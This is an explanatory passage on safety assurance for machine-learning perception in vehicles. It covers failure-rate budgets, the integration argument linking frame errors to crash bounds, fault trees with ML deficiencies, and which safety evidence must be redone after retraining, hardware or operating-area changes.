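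The per-demand column is for functions that the system needs no more than about once a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 on one demand a year is roughly 1 in 100 million per hour, which agrees with the per-hour column. With ten demands an hour, the model would need a miss probability of 1 in a billion per demand to match the hardware.

Whether the van needs such a model depends on how often a miss injures someone. Werling and colleagues describe the safety framework for BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away. For hazards that arise briefly, they calculate the rate of injuries as

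$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = \lambda_s \, p_b \, p_c \, p_i$$

Here λ_s is how often the scenario occurs per hour, p_b the probability that the system reacts wrongly, p_c the probability that a collision follows, and p_i the probability that the collision causes the injury in question. In an illustrative example, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours. A wrong reaction always causes a collision, and a tenth of the collisions are fatal. If the designers allow this scenario one death per billion hours, the system can react wrongly in at most 1 in 2 million cases. Showing this for a single sensor would take about 2 million successful trials, so the design uses a camera, a radar and a lidar, and brakes when two of them agree.

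For situations that last, such as following a lorry, Werling and colleagues multiply the share of driving time spent in each situation by an hourly failure rate. Both calculations give injuries per hour, so engineers can add the results.

A camera supplier usually doesn't know how often each scenario will occur in the customer's vehicle. ISO 21448 allows it to develop the camera anyway, as an "element out of context". *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* explains that the supplier then documents its assumptions about use, the allowed rate of each insufficiency, and the requirements for integration. The vehicle maker has to check them. If the supplier assumed one pedestrian an hour and the vehicle encounters ten, the hourly miss rate will be ten times what the supplier expected, even though the camera meets its specification.

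### A brief miss and a lasting fault

Adding the two rates treats a hardware failure and a missed pedestrian as equal, but one hardware failure can cause many misses. If the van lasts 8,000 hours, like the car in the earlier hardware example, an undetected failure leaves on average 4,000 hours and 40,000 pedestrians still to come. If the camera misses them all, the hardware causes

$$10^{-8} \times 40{,}000 = 4 \times 10^{-4}$$

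missed pedestrians per hour, compared with 10 × 10⁻⁴ for the model. Its share of the total rises from 1 in 100,000 to more than a quarter. With a workshop check every 400 hours, the hardware's contribution falls to a fiftieth of the model's. For the hardware, finding faults sooner can therefore be worth far more than making them rarer, at least if the parts are already good.

The 4,000 hours are realistic only if nobody notices the fault. In a van that relies on the camera alone, the first few missed pedestrians would reveal it, possibly through an accident. If the camera only backs up an attentive driver, the fault could stay hidden for years, although the driver would prevent most of the harm.

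The model's misses also vary in how much harm they do. The camera may detect a person late rather than never, and even a late detection can reduce the speed of the collision. Werling and colleagues therefore record the distance at which each sensor detects an obstacle, instead of a pass or fail.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) likewise models vehicles that overlook a hazard for a short time and may still recover. With the parameters chosen for its simulations, perception and the driving policy (the software that decides how to respond) rarely both failed on the same hazard. Much more often, perception was right and the driving policy failed. A better camera would not have helped in those cases, so the claim about the sensor supports the claim about the vehicle only when combined with separate evidence about planning and braking.

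The two kinds of failure also affect different people. A broken processor affects one van and everyone near it, while a model that misses wheelchair users does so in every van that uses it. The average miss rate can still look acceptable because wheelchair users make up few of the encounters. The sensor claim should therefore state the miss rate for the worst-affected group and the longest time a fault can go undetected, along with the hourly total.

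### The integration argument

The injury formula uses the probability that the system reacts wrongly in a whole scenario, but developers mostly test models on single frames. The integration argument by Salay and colleagues connects the two. As a formula, it limits the probability P of a crash caused by a perception error to

$$P \le r + \sum_i E_i \, M_i \, C_i$$

For each scenario i, E is the exposure (how often the scenario occurs), M is the probability of a hazardous sequence of errors, and C is the probability that a crash follows. The residual r covers crashes in unlisted scenarios. Every step above the test results is mathematical, so engineers can calculate a limit on frame errors from a crash target, or estimate crashes from measured errors.

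The worked example uses a lidar detector, but the method also suits cameras. A car driving at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car, which the detector may miss. The table shows what each link requires.

| Link | What engineers must show | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| List of scenarios | Scenarios don't overlap, and crashes outside the list are rare enough | Left open, because the example has one scenario |
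| Exposure | How often the scenario occurs | A stopped car every 500 metres |
| Error pattern | No crash from missed detections can happen without this pattern | At least 14 missed frames |
| Crash probability | How often the pattern ends in a crash | Assumed to be always |
| Visual conditions | How common each condition is | At most 4.3% of scenes are crowded |
| Linking formula | How frame errors combine into the pattern | Independent errors over up to 55 frames |
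| Frame errors | Test results for this scenario in each condition | At most 6.7% in ordinary scenes and 11.0% in crowded ones |

The error pattern depends on conventional components as well as the detector. The tracking software stops tracking the car after nine missed frames. Simulation and calculation showed that a 0.48-second pause in braking, or five more frames, could then be enough to cause a crash.

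The linking formula gives a probability of about 1 in 87,000 for the pattern in an ordinary scene and 1 in 490 in a crowded one. Weighting these by how common each kind of scene is gives about 1 in 10,000 per approach, and multiplying that by the exposure gives a final limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

That limit is less reassuring than it looks, because Salay and colleagues state it per frame. An hour contains 36,000 frames, so the limit comes to one crash every 126 hours. The example deliberately assumes a stopped car at every junction and a crash after every hazardous pattern, so this figure isn't a prediction. It does show that a component's failure probability means little to a vehicle maker without its unit.

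The calculation also shows that the next step is to test the detector on more crowded frames. Crowded scenes account for 89% of the limit, although the detector missed a smaller share of the cars ahead in crowded frames (4.5%) than in ordinary ones (5.2%). The limit for crowded scenes is higher because the test had only 67 crowded frames, compared with 1,479 ordinary ones, and so needed a much larger margin for sampling error. If 1,479 crowded frames gave the same 4.5%, the overall limit would fall almost ninefold without any change to the detector.

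The weakest part of the example is its assumption that errors are independent, which Salay and colleagues concede doesn't hold for unusual cars. If the detector always misses 1 car in 1,000, the probability of the hazardous pattern is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the calculated limit. The residual is also hard to justify. One suggestion is to base it on an American list of scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave a residual of 0.6%. But those crashes involved human drivers, who rarely make some of the mistakes a detector can cause, such as braking for a pedestrian on a poster.

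The argument assumes that every component other than the detector works as designed. Salay and colleagues say engineers could instead assume some failure rate for the camera, but would then have to include the resulting crashes. For the pedestrian camera, the conventional branch covers these failures. Exposure stays the same, and when an undetected fault blacks out the picture, the probability of the hazardous pattern is 1. If a fault only degrades the picture, engineers have to get the probability from fault-injection tests.

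### Fault trees with deficiencies

A fault tree shows how smaller failures combine to cause a hazard. An "or" gate means that any one of the events below it is enough, and an "and" gate means that all of them must happen. Engineers use the tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that cause the hazard.

Aviation's recommended practice is to leave errors in ordinary software out of fault trees and assign failure rates only to hardware. Pai adds an event for insufficient model performance, next to one for random hardware failures, and acknowledges that this departs from convention.

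Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* makes this addition systematic. The 2023 slides describe work at Siemens on a rover that brakes automatically to avoid collisions. The rover measures distance with ultrasonic sensors, detects pedestrians with a camera and a YOLO network, and combines the results. The tree contains both ordinary failures and "deficiencies", each an insufficiency together with the condition that triggers it. Every component has its own small tree, and these trees connect along the same paths as the signals. A hardware engineer and an ML engineer can therefore each write the part they know.

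The benefit is easiest to see in a simplified version. Suppose the rover brakes if either the ultrasonic sensor or the camera reports a person. Apart from brake failure, a collision then requires both to fail:

| Ultrasonic sensor | Camera | Analysis that finds the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | Broken | Hardware analysis |
| Weak echo from soft clothing | Network misses the person in dim light | Analysis of insufficiencies |
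| Broken | Network misses the person in dim light | Combined tree only |
| Weak echo from soft clothing | Broken | Combined tree only |

A separate hardware analysis would treat the network as reliable and conclude that the camera can compensate for a broken ultrasonic sensor. A separate analysis of the network would assume that the ultrasonic sensor works. Both would miss the combinations of a hardware fault and a network error, which could be the most common failure combinations in practice, because a sensor may stay broken for weeks while dim light returns every evening.

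The rover's other hazard is an unintended stop. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, a single false alarm will stop the rover. Requiring both sensors to agree would prevent most of these stops, but either sensor could then cause a collision by missing someone. Engineers can check both hazards in the same model before choosing how the sensors trigger the brakes.

Zeller's qualitative case study lists the combinations so that engineers can see where protection is missing. It doesn't calculate their probabilities because no method for quantifying deficiencies was available. Zeller also found that modeling the insufficiency and its triggering condition separately is sometimes better. This matters if heavy rain degrades both sensors, since the two deficiencies would otherwise look like unrelated events.

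#### One design and several kinds of evidence

Werling and colleagues object to writing separate safety concepts for ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, though they accept the separation for simpler systems with an attentive driver. In a lane-keeping system, for example, a limit on steering force prevents violent swerves caused by malfunctions, and the driver corrects milder errors. At Level 3 the driver may not be watching, so the same redundant sensors have to deal with both a broken camera and a missed obstacle. Two documents would then describe one design, and engineers would have to keep them consistent and look for gaps between them.

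This is a good reason not to divide the hazard analysis or the design, but a much weaker objection to dividing the evidence. Werling and colleagues divide the evidence themselves. They address random hardware failures with fault trees or similar models that use component failure rates, software faults with strict development processes, and insufficiencies with simulations based on measured performance.

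### Adding up the numbers or judging the branches

Engineers disagree about whether the joined claim should be a number. Werling and colleagues argue that even approximate calculations often lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative ones. Engineers following ISO 26262 are expected to resolve every error they identify, but testers of a perception system will always find another one, so somebody eventually has to decide that the remaining errors are acceptable. BMW's framework does this by requiring injury rates to be lower than those of human drivers by a safety factor, and engineers need a total injury rate to make that comparison.

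Estimating how often a dramatic hazard occurs can also show that it adds little risk. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree falls into the gap in front of a car in a motorway traffic jam about 6 times per billion hours. Even if the system never reacts and a tenth of these collisions cause severe injuries, the rate of severe-injury collisions is 0.6 per billion hours, so they accept the risk without adding a requirement.

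In Pai's example, a numerical budget gives the ML team its target. The budget allows the aircraft's alert to malfunction once in 1,000 flight hours. The model's share of this is 4 missed alerts per 10,000 flights, or 2 per 10,000 signs, because an average flight passes two signs. With only a qualitative rating such as "high reliability", the team would not have known when to stop improving the model.

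*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) opposes applying such methods to ML. It treats software and ML failures as systematic, so estimating their rate doesn't reveal the design flaw that causes them. A team whose total failure rate is below its limit has little reason to find out why the camera misses wheelchair users. A list of cut sets or an open defeater would keep the team's attention on that question.

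Werling and colleagues also leave software faults out of the total because no method for measuring software reliability is widely accepted. A post-processing bug that discards people at the edge of the picture would therefore endanger them without raising the calculated rate.

The disagreement depends partly on what "random" means. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* cites the non-deterministic behaviour of ML models as one reason why hardware methods don't apply. But a detector that has stopped learning is deterministic, and Pai's failure probability depends instead on how often each condition occurs. Engineers can estimate those frequencies more realistically for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h than for a whole city. Pai assumes that frame errors are independent to set requirements, but notes that engineers can't use the same assumption to verify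 that the model meets them.

A numerical total is more useful for rejecting a camera than for accepting one. If a realistic estimate from the known causes exceeds the vehicle's limit, good reviews can't make up for it. If the estimate is below the limit, the writer still needs the software evidence, the cut sets and an answer to each serious defeater. But a cautious upper bound, such as one crash in 126 hours, doesn't justify rejection, because better data might reduce it.

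### What a change reopens

Bloomfield and colleagues have a separate template for change, with the top claim that the system will remain safe in future. Supporting this claim means showing that the agreed changes are adequate, that engineers implement and deploy them correctly, and that the organisation can deal with further changes. The claim about correct implementation has separate branches for ML and other components. For the other components, Bloomfield and colleagues assume that existing engineering processes are good enough. For ML, they expect regression tests showing that the new version performs as well as the old one, and further checks for unintended behaviour.

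They also expect the two branches to end differently. In their example, evidence removes the doubt about conventional changes, but the doubt about ML changes stays on the diagram because new tests may not be enough to refute it.

A change to one part requires work on the other if it alters something that the other part assumed or used in a calculation. The interface contract lists many of these assumptions, and the integration argument and the fault tree add more. For the pedestrian camera, the main consequences are:

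| Change | Conventional part | ML part | Joined claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Timing and heat tests if it needs more computation; a new look at which hardware faults are dangerous | New recognition tests in every situation | New frame error rates and totals; guard thresholds |
| New lens or image chip | New type tests, failure analysis and calibration | Recognition tests on the new camera's pictures; perhaps retraining | Contract limits and fault tree |
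| New processor | New failure rates; timing, heat and interference tests | Comparison of outputs with those from the old processor | Frame rate and error patterns |
| New operating area | New type tests if heat, cold or road salt exceeds the tested limits | Data and trials with local people, roads and weather | Exposure, speeds and mix of conditions |

Retraining is the most frequent of these changes, and the integration argument limits the work it requires. Salay and colleagues point out that retraining directly affects only the claims about frame errors. Engineers can rerun the same test sets, and the higher-level limits follow automatically. Engineers should still replace the test sets from time to time, because developers who see the results after each round may tune the model to those pictures. The exposure changes only if the vehicle's behaviour depended on the old model's weaknesses,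 for example if it avoided busy roads because the old detector did badly there.

A faster processor can make the system less safe. Suppose the stopped-car system moves to a chip that handles 20 frames a second instead of 10, with the same error rate per frame. The tracker still drops a car after nine missed frames, but these now last 0.45 seconds instead of 0.9. With the same formula, the probability of a hazardous pattern in ordinary scenes rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 8,000. Raising the tracker's limit to 18 frames would bring the calculated probability below its original value. But successive frames would be more alike at the higher rate, so engineers would have to recheck the independence assumption.

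A new operating area can change the result even if the camera stays the same. If 20% of the scenes in a new city are crowded, instead of at most 4.3%, the limit on the hazardous pattern in the stopped-car example becomes four times higher. A faster road would also change the hazardous pattern, because a shorter pause in braking could then cause a crash.

Teams need to decide in advance what counts as a regression. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) reports industry experience in which inconsistent performance thresholds and unclear policies on regressions led to more work later. Suppose a retrained model misses 30% fewer adults but 10% more children. A team would release it under a rule based only on total misses, but not under one based on misses in each group. If the team chooses the rule after seeing the results, it will be tempted to pick the one that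 allows the release.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a phased release when engineers can't fully predict the effect of an ML change. Several versions may then be in use at once, so the safety case has to cover each of them. Waiting for more evidence also keeps the old model in use, which is a risk if it has a known flaw. In the meantime, the operator can restrict where the system runs, and BMW's framework includes temporary deactivation on particular stretches of road.
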